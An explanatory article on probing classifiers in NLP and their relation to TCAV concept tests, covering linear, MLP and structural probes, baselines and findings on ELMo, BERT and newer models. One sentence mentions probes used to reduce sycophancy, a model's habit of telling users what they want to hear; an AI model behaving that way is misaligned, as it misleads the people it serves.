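# Probing classifiers in natural language processing and their relation to concept testing with TCAV

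## Probes and concept tests: the basic ideas

A probing classifier, or probe, is a simple model trained to predict a property of an input, such as a word's part of speech or a sentence's tense, from the numbers a larger neural network computes internally. The larger network stays unchanged. If the probe predicts the property better than chance on examples it was not trained on, the network's internal numbers carry information about that property. Researchers use probes mainly in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and this work was most active between 2016 and 2019.

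Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) comes from image recognition. Much like probing, it starts by training a simple classifier on the internal activations of a trained network. The researcher then takes a direction from the classifier and calculates how the network's output would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction.

Probes and concept tests both deal with the problem that the numbers inside a neural network come without labels. The people who build a network decide how it learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of such networks.

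### From text to vectors

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, and passes the new list to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the final outputs are good. The list of numbers that a layer computes for one input, or for one word of it, is called an activation. Other names for it are "hidden state" and "representation". A list of numbers in a fixed order is a vector, and a vector is also a point in space. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and three fix a point in a room. The geometry works the same way for 768 numbers, although nobody can picture a point in that space.

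Before a network can process a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each one, called the token's embedding. A sentence of ten tokens enters the network as a row of ten vectors. Each layer replaces that row with a new row of ten, computing each new vector partly from the vectors at other positions. After a few layers, the activation for the third token reflects much of the sentence around it. Researchers who want a single vector for the whole sentence can average the vectors in the row or take the one at a chosen position.

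Older word embeddings are only a lookup table, with one vector for each word whatever the sentence. In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) gives the example of the English word "put", which can be present or past tense. A classifier that receives only the vector for "put" cannot get both cases right.

### A boundary and its perpendicular

Suppose each activation has just two numbers, so that it can be plotted as a point, and a researcher plots the activations of many verbs, with past-tense verbs in red and present-tense verbs in blue. A linear classifier separates the colours with a straight line. To do this, it computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the two numbers plus a constant, and predicts "past" whenever the score is above zero.

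Suppose training produces the score 2 × (first number) + 1 × (second number) − 4. The activation (3, 1) scores 3, so the prediction is past, while (1, 1) scores −1, so the prediction is present. The boundary is the set of points that score zero, such as (2, 0) and (1, 2). Moving along the boundary keeps the score at zero. A step in the direction (2, 1), given by the two weights, raises the score more than a step of the same length in any other direction. This direction is perpendicular to the boundary and is called the boundary's normal vector.

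With 768 numbers, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface of 767 dimensions, and the rest works the same way. If h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant, the score is w · h + b, and w is the normal vector. A linear classifier with two classes therefore bases its prediction only on where the activation lies along the direction of w, and differences in the hundreds of directions perpendicular to w have no effect. Probe users mostly care how often the prediction is right, while TCAV users want the direction itself because they can add it to an activation.

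For more than two classes, such as a dozen parts of speech, the classifier computes one weighted sum per class and picks the class with the highest sum. Köhn proved that each class then has a single convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. High accuracy therefore implies that nouns lie together in one such region of the space and verbs in another. Köhn considered this a fairly strong statement about how the space is laid out, and it is one reason to prefer linear probes over more flexible ones.

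### ELMo and BERT

Most of the classic probing work on language concerns two language models from 2018. Language models are networks trained to predict words from other words, and these two give a word a different vector in each sentence.

The older of the two is ELMo, which Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Deep contextualized word representations*. One half of the model processes a sentence from left to right and predicts each next word, while the other half processes it from right to left and predicts each previous word. Each half has two LSTM layers, which process words one at a time and carry a running vector along. ELMo produces three vectors per word: one that ignores context, and one for each layer, made by joining the outputs of the two halves end to end. Peters and colleagues illustrate the effect of context with the word "play". In static embeddings, its nearest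 neighbours are words like "playing", "game" and "football". With ELMo, the nearest neighbour of "play" in a baseball report comes from another sports text, and that of a Broadway "play" comes from a sentence about actors.

Google's BERT followed within the year. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) built it from transformer layers, in which every position can draw directly on every other position, to its left and right. A model with access to both sides could copy the word it has to predict, so they chose 15% of the tokens at random, replaced most of these with a blank, and trained the network to restore the originals. The training text was about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, and the vocabulary has 30,000 word pieces. The smaller version has 12 layers with 768 numbers per token, and the larger has 24 layers with 1,024. For a sentence of ten tokens, the smaller BERT computes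 120 activation vectors, one per token at each layer, and a researcher can train a probe on the vectors from any layer.

*Deep contextualized word representations*, the paper that introduced ELMo, already used probes to compare the model's layers. A linear classifier given ELMo's vectors tagged parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* text with 97.3% accuracy from the first layer and 96.8% from the second. The best purpose-built system in the comparison reached 97.8%. The second layer did better on word senses, such as which meaning of "play" is intended. A nearest-neighbour method scored 67.4 out of 100 with the first layer and 69.0 with the second. These gaps are small, but an earlier model trained on translation showed the same pattern on both tasks, which makes an accident less likely. Syntax in the lower layers and meaning in the higher ones became one of the patterns researchers looked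 for in later models.

The practice has stayed in use longer than both models. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on finding security flaws in code, describes linear probes after each layer of a large language model as the typical set-up. It also lists uses that have emerged since 2018, including studying hallucinations and reducing sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear.

### Notation

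*Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's critical review of the method, sets out notation that makes later arguments easier to state. The network under study is the original model, f. It maps an input x to an output ŷ, and its activation for x at layer l is f_l(x). The probe, g, maps f_l(x) to ẑ, a prediction of a property z. In Belinkov's example, f predicts whether a text's sentiment is positive or negative, while g predicts parts of speech from f's activations.

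Probing involves two training runs, each with its own dataset. The first trains the model f on pairs (x, y), such as texts with sentiment labels. The second keeps the weights of f frozen and trains the probe g on pairs (x, z), such as texts with part-of-speech labels. The second run does not use y, which f was trained to predict. The accuracy of g depends on f, g and both datasets.

TCAV fits the same notation, with a human concept in place of the property z. A researcher collects examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations f_l(x) from those of other pictures. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector normal to the classifier's decision boundary, pointing toward the concept's side. The TCAV score is the share of inputs from a class, such as zebras, for which a tiny step from f_l(x) along the CAV would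 raise the network's score for that class.

### Where the two methods came from

Belinkov traces probing back to two 2015 papers, both on static word embeddings. Until then, researchers had evaluated embeddings mostly by checking whether they improved a larger system, which reveals little about what an embedding contains. Köhn instead trained linear classifiers to predict a word's part of speech, gender, case, number or tense from its vector alone, in seven languages from Basque to Swedish. He compared their accuracy with a lower bound, from always guessing the most common class, and an approximate upper bound, from giving each word its most frequent label. The better embeddings came close to the upper bound. In the same year, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, tested whether facts about the world could be recovered from word vectors.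 Word vectors were already known to place Italy nearer to Spain than to Germany, and the paper examined whether they also encode facts such as Italy's population of 60 million. A standard regression model recovered such facts with reasonable accuracy.

Researchers then moved from studying the lookup table to studying the network's own computations. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight looked for the syntax of the source sentence in the activations of a translation network trained without any grammar. They found that the network had learned some kinds of syntax as a by-product of learning to translate, but that others were missing.

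Probing took its present form when it was applied to sentence vectors. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers to recover a sentence's length, words and word order from its vector. With vectors from an LSTM, the classifier chose the right length band, out of eight, in 82% to 87% of cases. Surprisingly, a plain average of word vectors still gave 45% to 65%, against about 20% for guessing the most common band. Accuracy hardly fell when Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one, so the result did not depend much on some words being typical of long sentences. A better explanation is that the numbers in word vectors scatter around zero, so averaging more of them brings the result closer to zero, and the classifier can infer length from the size of the average. The averaged vectors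 therefore contained information about length, though nobody had trained them to hold it.

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, extended the programme to ten tasks with 100,000 training sentences each, and took more care to prevent shortcuts. In the tense task, for instance, no main verb form in the test sentences also occurs in training, so the classifier cannot memorise that "sensed" is past. Even so, a crude baseline that used only word statistics reached 77.7%, where chance is 50%. In 95% of the test sentences, the main verb has the same tense as most verbs in the sentence, so a classifier can often infer the answer from the other verbs.

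Computer vision researchers developed the idea independently. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared these probes to thermometers, which measure the temperature in many places without changing it. On ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand classes, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the raw image to 31% at the last block of layers, with almost no increases along the way.

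That result is possible, even though a layer cannot add information about the image that the layer before it lacked, because layers rearrange information into a form that a simple classifier can use. A linear probe measures how easily such a classifier can use the information, not how much information there is. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion, printed once as a photograph and once as the raw code of the image file. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the photograph. They also put probes on a small digit-recognition network before any training and found that its random layers cut the error from 8% to 2%. High probe accuracy therefore does not prove that the network learned the property during training.

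*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced TCAV, cites Alain and Bengio among the work that supports its approach. If linear classifiers can separate classes inside a network, it is reasonable to expect that they can also separate striped things from other things, and hence that a direction for stripes exists. But probe accuracy does not show whether the network's zebra score changes along that direction. Kim and colleagues measured this with a derivative, the rate at which the class score changes as the activation starts to move along the CAV.

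### Three questions

A restaurant chain has a model that reads customers' reviews and predicts how many stars each customer gave. The manager suspects that mentions of a long wait cause the low predictions, and hires someone to examine the model's internal workings.

The first question is whether the property can be read from the activations. The analyst labels some reviews as mentioning a wait and others as not, and trains a probe to predict the label from the activations. If the probe predicts the label for new reviews better than a stated baseline, the property is decodable. The second question is whether the output responds to the concept's direction. The analyst takes the direction that separates the two groups of reviews, calculates the effect of a small step along it, and checks whether the score for "one star" goes up. The third question is whether the model uses the property. To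 test this, the analyst must remove or change the information about waiting in the activations and compare the predicted stars before and after. If they shift as the manager's suspicion implies, the model uses the property.

A probe and a concept test can give different answers. The probe might predict the tense of the reviews very well, since tense is easy to read from most language models, even if none of the model's star ratings depend on it. If customers who had to wait also write more angrily, the direction that the classifier finds will point partly towards angry wording. A step along that direction may then raise the one-star score even if the model doesn't use the wait itself.

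Belinkov observes that early probing work largely assumed the third answer. One influential group held that a linear probe reveals the features a network uses, and that only more complex probes risk picking up features it does not use. The procedure does not guarantee this, because g is trained without the output of f. What g finds may therefore be only a correlation between the activation and the concept, as Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) warn in their survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts*. TCAV's main attraction is that it uses the output of f, but it still steps along a direction determined by the analyst's own examples.

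## Setting up a probing study

The most important decisions in a probing study come before training: what claim to test, what labelled data to use and which activations to give the probe. A mistake in any of these can produce a high accuracy that means little.

### The claim and the data

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a translation network's activations encode whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. To make this testable, the researcher has to specify the layer, the probe and a comparison. For example, the claim could be that a linear probe predicts the subject's number more accurately from the network's second layer than from plain word embeddings. The right comparison depends on the claim. Showing that the network learned the property in training requires a comparison with an untrained copy of the network, while a claim about depth requires a comparison with other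 layers.

A claim from a probing study should name the type of probe, because the result depends on it. In the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, John Hewitt notes that a probing study tests whether a model encodes a phenomenon in a way that the particular probe can extract. This does not directly answer whether the model has learned the phenomenon.

The researcher also needs a dataset in which every word or sentence is labeled for the property. The safest sources are collections of text that linguists have annotated by hand, such as the Penn Treebank, but these are limited in size. For *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) had about half a million hand-tagged Arabic words for training, and got 2.7 million by running an automatic tagger over the text of TED talks. They reported results for both kinds of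 label where both were available.

Automatic labels contain mistakes, which a probe can learn. Conneau and colleagues took many of their labels from a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. One of them checked 200 test sentences per task by hand and found that, in the subject-number task, the parser had correctly labelled the subject as singular or plural in 88% of sentences. A probe that always gave the true answer would therefore score about 88% against the parser's labels. Yet a probe reached 95.1% on the activations of a network trained to reproduce the same parser's output. That network had evidently learned the parser's errors, so this score, the best on the task, was probably an artefact.

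Labels should also be hard to guess from anything other than the property. Long sentences tend to have deeper grammatical trees, so a probe might seem to detect depth when it only detects length. Conneau and colleagues sampled their sentences so that length and depth were not correlated, and included long but shallow ones, such as a sentence of 22 tokens that is only five levels deep. They also gave every class the same number of examples, which keeps a probe from scoring well by always predicting the most common class. Even with these precautions, the other words often reveal the answer, as they do with tense. In 76% of the test sentences for subject number, the subject's number is also the more common one in the sentence.

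### Layers, pooling and freezing

Researchers usually train a separate probe on each layer because they don't know in advance which layer encodes a property in the most accessible form. This takes little compute, because they can run the text through the original model once and store the activations.

A language model computes a vector of activations for each token, but grammatical labels apply to words. If the tokenizer splits "embeddings" into two tokens, the researcher has to reduce two vectors to one. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, averaged the vectors of a word's tokens, and described their scores for BERT as a lower bound for that reason. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used only the first token of each word. This is simpler, but many languages mark grammar at the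 end of a word, so the probe relies on the model having carried that information over to the first token.

Aduah and Meyer represented a whole text by the activation of a special token that the model adds for this purpose. Conneau and colleagues compared two ways of getting a sentence vector from an LSTM. One takes the activation at the last position, and the other takes the largest value of each entry across all positions. Networks built in these two ways translated English into French about equally well. But when a probe had to recognise sentences in which one word had been replaced with an unsuitable one, it scored 52.0% with the last activation, barely above chance, and 73.2% with the largest values. A low score can thus come from the pooling method, even if the network computed something useful before pooling.

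The researcher keeps the original model's weights frozen while training the probe. Otherwise, training would change the activations to suit the new task, and the probe's accuracy would no longer describe the original model.

### Splitting, training and reporting

The researcher divides the labelled examples into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set for the final score. Conneau and colleagues chose the size of the probe's hidden layer on a validation set of 10,000 sentences. They used different target nouns in each of the three sets, and different verbs in the tense task, because a random split would have let the probe memorise words. They also removed the probing sentences from the 30 million sentences on which they trained one of their networks. A researcher can rarely be sure that the training data of a model trained on much of the web excludes the probing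 sentences.

Training a probe is routine. The probe gives each label a probability, and an optimiser adjusts the probe's weights to make the correct labels more probable. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) describes a typical current recipe, which standardises the activations so that no entry dominates because of its scale, goes through the training data up to 100 times, and cuts the step size tenfold whenever progress stalls.

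Barez and colleagues recommend reporting the trend across layers as well as the best score, and repeating the experiment with other random seeds and data splits. If a researcher tries 24 layers and reports only the highest test accuracy, that score will be partly due to luck. Choosing the layer on the validation set is safer.

### Probes for words and pairs of words

The weighted sums of a linear probe with several classes can be written together as s = Wh + b, with one row of W for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

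p(c) = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

The softmax function converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for noun, verb and adjective into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With twelve parts of speech and activations of 768 numbers, a linear probe has 9,228 adjustable values.

An MLP probe puts a hidden layer in between:

p = softmax(W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

The function σ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Aduah and Meyer used 50 hidden units, which would take about 39,000 adjustable values for the same twelve classes. An MLP can learn rules that no weighted sum can express. Suppose one entry of an activation is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and another entry does the same for the verb. The subject and verb agree if the two entries have the same sign. No straight line separates the two cases of agreement from the two cases of disagreement, but an MLP with two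 hidden units can separate them.

Researchers disagree about whether a probe should be more powerful than a linear classifier. Belinkov and colleagues used a probe with one hidden layer, reasoning that a non-linear classifier should be able to extract useful information from good activations. They also tried a linear probe and got lower accuracy but similar trends. In a review, Belinkov mentions other studies that found the same pattern, but adds that the ranking of two networks can reverse once researchers account for how well a probe can memorise random labels.

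Some properties concern two words, such as whether one is the grammatical head of the other, meaning the word on which it depends. Joining the two vectors end to end and using a linear probe doesn't work well here. The probe would add one score for the dependent word to another for the candidate head, so the same candidate would win for every word in the sentence. A bilinear probe multiplies the entries of the two vectors with each other:

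score(i, j) = h_iᵀ U h_j + b

The matrix U has a weight for every pair of entries, about 590,000 for vectors of 768 numbers. The preferred head can now differ from word to word. *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), a discussion of syntax in language models, mentions this type of probe among methods for finding grammatical links.

### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning wanted to test whether the geometry of the activations matches the whole parse tree, which is a stronger test than whether a probe can find each word's head. In a dependency tree, every word except the root is linked to its head, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In Hewitt's example, "The chef who went to the store was out of food", the words "store" and "was" are next to each other but four links apart in the tree, while "chef" and "was" are one link apart.

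A network has to keep many kinds of information in its activations, so the raw distances between them need not match the tree. The structural probe therefore learns a matrix B that maps each activation into a new space, and compares squared distances there with distances in the tree:

d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training looks for the B that minimises the average error over all pairs of words. For a sentence of n words with tree distances t(i, j), the error is

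(1/n²) Σ_{i,j} | t(i, j) − d(i, j) |

In the sentence "Dogs chase cats", both nouns depend on the verb. Suppose the activations are (2, 5, 1) for "dogs", (1, 0, 1) for "chase" and (1, 5, 2) for "cats". The middle entry is large for the nouns and zero for the verb. Let B be the matrix that keeps only the first and third entries.

| Pair | Distance in the tree | Squared distance before B | Squared distance after B |
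|---|---|---|---|
| dogs, chase | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| chase, cats | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| dogs, cats | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Before the mapping, "dogs" and "cats" are closest because they are both nouns. The errors for the three pairs are 25, 25 and 0. The formula counts each pair in both orders, so the sentence's error is 100/9, or about 11.1. After the mapping, "dogs" is at (2, 1), "chase" at (1, 1) and "cats" at (1, 2). These points form a right angle at the verb, and the error is zero. Three words are easy to fit, so the hypothesis is interesting only because a single B has to work for thousands of sentences, including ones it wasn't trained on.

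The example also shows a benefit of squaring. With ordinary distances, a verb with three dependents would have to lie exactly halfway between each pair of them, which is impossible. Squared distances avoid this problem because each dependent can branch off at a right angle to the others. Hewitt and Manning report that squared distances worked better in practice.

To recover a tree from the predicted distances, the researcher looks for the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total length. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) uses Prim's algorithm, which starts from one word and repeatedly adds the nearest unconnected word. In the example, it links both nouns to the verb. The distances do not show which end of a link is the head, so Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to make the squared length of each word's transformed vector match the word's depth in the tree.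 For "Dogs chase cats", the depths are 1, 0 and 1, and a mapping that keeps only a fifth of the middle entry reproduces them exactly.

Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on the Penn Treebank and measured the share of links that it placed correctly, ignoring direction.

| Input to the probe | Links placed correctly |
|---|---|
| None: each word linked to the next | 48.9% |
| ELMo's context-free word vectors | 26.8% |
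| The same vectors, averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7% |
| The same vectors, passed through an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The low scores in the upper rows suggest that the probe cannot work out the grammar by itself from just any informative vectors. The depth version identified the root of the sentence in 90.1% of cases at layer 16 of BERT-large. The syntactic information was also compact. BERT-large has 1,024 numbers per token, but mapping them to more than 64 or 128 dimensions with B did not improve accuracy.

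Hewitt and Manning acknowledge that a deep network used as a probe would almost certainly parse better. They accepted lower accuracy so that they could make a precise claim about the representation space, which seems a good choice because they were not trying to build a parser. Hewitt also tested the probe on sentences with plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The probe still placed the verb close to its subject, even when the verb had the wrong, plural form, so number agreement alone does not explain the result. But he tested only a few examples, and the trees contained errors that a real parser would not make, such as attaching "the" to a verb.

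### What the early studies found

Probing is most informative when researchers change one thing about the network at a time, as Belinkov and colleagues did with translation. They trained LSTM networks on TED talks, froze the encoder (the part that processes the source sentence), and trained MLP probes to predict each word's part of speech and full morphological tag. Arabic had 1,969 full morphological tags.

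The largest difference came from how the encoder represented its input words. Measured against hand-made labels, the probe on an Arabic-to-English translation network tagged 80.3% of words correctly when the encoder used one fixed input vector per word, and 93.7% when it built the vector from the word's letters. In the Arabic-to-Hebrew network, building vectors from letters raised accuracy by 14 points overall and by almost 38 points on words that had not occurred in training. This makes sense because Arabic has a prefix for "the" and a suffix for most plurals.

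Belinkov and colleagues also found that the first of two encoder layers was better for tagging than the second in every language pair. Adding the second layer still improved the translations, and they suggested that higher layers deal more with meaning. They then trained networks to translate the same Arabic sentences into different languages. The activations were best for tagging when the target was English, followed by German and then Hebrew, even though Hebrew, like Arabic, has rich morphology. The English network may have been better trained, since translating into English is easier. To check whether good output is enough to produce activations useful for tagging, they trained a network to copy Arabic sentences. It copied them almost perfectly, but its activations were worse for tagging than those of the translation networks.

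Conneau and colleagues studied sentence vectors more broadly, using ten tasks to compare several kinds of network and ways of training them. The table gives the results for one of their better networks, an LSTM trained to translate English into French. The ceiling is their estimate of the best score one could reasonably expect, though a probe can exceed it on some tasks by learning patterns in the parser's output.

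| Task | Commonest answer | Averaged word vectors | LSTM, linear probe | LSTM, MLP probe | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length band of the sentence | 20.0 | 66.6 | 79.3 | 80.1 | 100 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 58.3 | not used | 100 |
| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 45.7 | 51.7 | 84.0 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 80.5 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped? | 50.0 | 50.8 | 71.2 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
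| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 87.8 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 88.1 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Number of the object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 86.3 | 89.1 | 86.5 |
| One word replaced? | 50.0 | 54.2 | 69.9 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Two clauses in reverse order? | 50.0 | 54.8 | 71.8 | 75.4 | 85.0 |

An average of word vectors loses word order, so it does little better than chance at spotting swapped words. Its high score for tense shows that a probe can answer some apparently grammatical questions without any grammar. The linear probe came within three points of the MLP on most tasks, but the gap was larger for tree depth, replaced words and reversed clauses, which arguably need the most subtle knowledge. The same LSTM with random weights scored 73.3% on replaced words, which is a reason for some caution about that result.

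The LSTM did worse than the plain average at identifying individual words. But across all the sentence vectors in the study, scores on that task correlated positively with performance on every practical application, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. Conneau and colleagues concluded that those applications require little abstract knowledge of language. A network can therefore do well in applications even if grammar is easier to decode from another network's vectors.

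The best-known result about layers comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* examined whether BERT's layers follow a similar order to the stages of older language software, which first found parts of speech, then grammatical structure, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. The study used edge probing, which Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) had introduced. The probe receives the activations for one or two stretches of a sentence and predicts a label for them, such as "subject of". Since it has no access to the other words, any information about the rest of the sentence has to come from BERT. The same format suits all eight tasks in the study, which makes the results easier to compare.

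They measured the role of each layer in two ways. In one, the probe received a weighted sum of all the layers and learned the weights during training. The average layer number, weighted in this way, indicates where the probe found the most useful activations. In the other, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain Δ_l from adding layer l. The expected layer is

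Σ_l (l × Δ_l) / Σ_l Δ_l

If adding layers 1, 2 and 3 brings gains of 6, 3 and 1 points, the expected layer is (6 + 6 + 3)/10 = 1.5.

On both measures, parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The order was the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was more spread out. However, the two measures gave different depths. In the larger model, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney, Das and Pavlick attribute this to easy examples, which a probe can guess from shallow clues in the early layers. The order is therefore better supported than any claim that a property is located in a particular layer.

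The order is also only an average. In a sentence beginning "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes on the early layers label "toronto" as a place. The label changes to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probes for semantic roles identify "toronto" as the thing that someone "smoked", or beat. Other researchers have since re-examined the order by erasing properties from the activations.

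### Newer models and other languages

Much of the classic probing work used English and a few other well-resourced languages. Aduah and Meyer probed seven multilingual models on six African languages: Swahili, Igbo, Hausa, Luganda, isiXhosa and Naija Pidgin. They trained MLP probes on each layer to predict parts of speech, names of people and places, and the topics of news articles.

Information about parts of speech and names was strongest in the middle to late layers, while news topics were about equally decodable in all layers. This fits the finding that syntax is more localised than meaning in BERT. Parts of speech appeared earlier in BERT, but the two results are not directly comparable because the measures differ. Tenney, Das and Pavlick measured how much each layer added to the ones before it, whereas Aduah and Meyer assessed each layer separately, after subtracting the accuracy that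 a probe can get by memorising random labels.

Their more practical finding is that the best score for a language nearly always came from a model whose latest round of training had included that language. The two exceptions were both for Luganda, where the best model had been adapted to isiXhosa and three closely related languages. Luganda is also a Bantu language, so some knowledge apparently carries over. Igbo, whose family is poorly represented in the training data of all seven models, had the weakest results for parts of speech.

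Researchers have also applied the structural probe to large language models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* follows the original method, training a probe on ordinary dependency trees. The probe has 64 dimensions, which matches Hewitt and Manning's finding about compactness. The paper then uses the probe to measure the distance between two chosen words in specially constructed English sentences, and a regression to test whether that distance changes with the type of construction.

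In such measurements, the probe may be responding to simpler clues rather than abstract grammar. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) examines this possibility by evaluating two syntactic probes under a range of linguistic conditions. Linking every word to the next one gets 48.9% of the links right, so a probe can gain a lot from closeness in the sentence alone, and an average score over ordinary text doesn't measure how much. Sentences like the one about the chef are a better test because neighbours in the text are far apart in the tree.

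### Why linear probes might work

Linear probes succeed so often that their success needs an explanation. Zhang and McCoy (2026) propose one based on fillers and roles in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. A filler is a piece of content, such as the word "chef", and a role is a position in a structure, such as "subject". They hypothesize that a network stores a sentence by combining each filler with its role and adding up the results.

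Suppose, for example, that "chef" is the vector (2, 1) and "actor" is (0, 3). A network that added the two would get (2, 4) for both "the chef will see the actor" and "the actor will see the chef". Now suppose that the role of subject is (1, 0) and that of object is (0, 1). Combining a filler with a role means multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other, which gives a grid of numbers. The sum of the grids for the first sentence has (2, 1) in its first column and (0, 3) in its second, and the columns are swapped for the other sentence. Multiplying the grid by (1, 0) gives the first column, which is the subject. In general, if the role vectors are linearly independent, each role j has a vector u_j that recovers its filler and cancels all the others.

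The hypothesis adds that the activation h is a linear transformation of this grid, with a matrix W and a constant b. Recovering the subject then takes three steps: undo W as far as possible, multiply by u_j, and compare the result with the vector of every known filler. Each step is linear, so they combine into a single linear probe with the weights

W_probe = F(u_jᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺

Here F contains the filler vectors, W⁺ is the approximate inverse of W, and ⊗ I applies u_j to every row of the grid. On this account, the probes for subject and object use the same filler vectors and differ only in the role they look up.

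Zhang and McCoy tested this on language models including Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, with sentences of the form "the linguist will see the student". The subject and object came from a list of 77 occupations and the verb from a list of five. Ordinary linear probes, trained on the last layer's activation for the full stop, identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. Zhang and McCoy then fitted the filler-role formula to the activations and calculated probe weights from the fitted formula instead of training the probes as classifiers. The calculated probes were about as accurate as the trained ones.

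This makes the account a serious candidate, but the test conditions were favourable. All the sentences had the same structure, and Zhang and McCoy specified the fillers and roles by hand. The formula explained more than 60% of the variation in the language models' activations, so the activations may also have other structure. For models designed to produce sentence vectors, it explained more than 90%.

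Zhang and McCoy's experiments with small recurrent networks also show where linear probes can fail. The networks had to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens, and in some networks linear probes could not reliably identify the tokens at certain positions. The probes calculated from the formula failed at the same positions. Yet when Zhang and McCoy replaced the networks' activations with the formula's approximations, the networks still produced the correct output 99.97% of the time on average. The information about those tokens was therefore present in a form the networks could use, even though a linear probe could not fully decode it.

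## Judging a probe's accuracy

Belinkov asks whether a probe accuracy of 87.8% is high or low, and what a researcher should compare it with. On the subject-number task of Conneau and colleagues, it would almost reach their ceiling of 88.0%. On their word-content task it would be disappointing, since a plain average of word vectors gets 91.6%. It would be even worse for part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, got 89.9% without a network by giving each word its most frequent tag from the training data, regardless of context.

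### Baselines and upper bounds

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common class. In a more demanding one, the probe uses static word embeddings instead of the network's activations. In another, it uses activations from a copy of the network with random weights. Conneau and colleagues report all three baselines for subject number.

| What the prediction rests on | Accuracy on subject number |
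|---|---|
| Commonest answer | 50.0 |
| Length of the sentence | 50.3 |
| Word statistics | 68.9 |
| Averaged word vectors | 82.1 |
| LSTM with random weights | 85.8 |
| Upper bound | 88.0 |
| LSTM trained to translate into French | 90.3 |

A score of 87.8% would beat always guessing the most common answer by almost 38 points, so subject number would certainly be decodable. It would beat the averaged word vectors by less than 6 points, and only this margin can count as evidence that the network makes use of word order and context. The network's training could explain only the 2 points by which the score would beat the random network. A paper that gives only the first comparison makes the result look far more impressive than one that gives the third.

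An upper bound on accuracy shows how much a probe could still improve. Belinkov mentions getting one by measuring how well people do, taking the best published result, or training a separate model to predict the property directly from the text. Conneau and colleagues paid online workers to judge 1,000 test sentences for each of the tasks with altered sentences. In the task where one word had been replaced, the majority vote was right 81.2% of the time. Some replacements had produced acceptable sentences, such as one in which a man pulls out a "large round onion" instead of a cork. A probe that scores 75% on this task is therefore only about 6 percentage points below the human result.

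### Untrained networks

The random network in the table did surprisingly well, and training made almost no difference on some tasks. Training the LSTM to translate into French raised its score by 7.2 points for object number but only 0.3 points for tense, and lowered its score for word content from 88.8% to 58.3%. However, this LSTM took word vectors from a trained model as input, so its activations inherited whatever those vectors encode.

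Zhang and Bowman removed that advantage by making the word vectors random as well. They trained MLP probes to predict parts of speech and varied the number of labelled sentences.

| Labelled sentences for the probe | Most frequent tag per word | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

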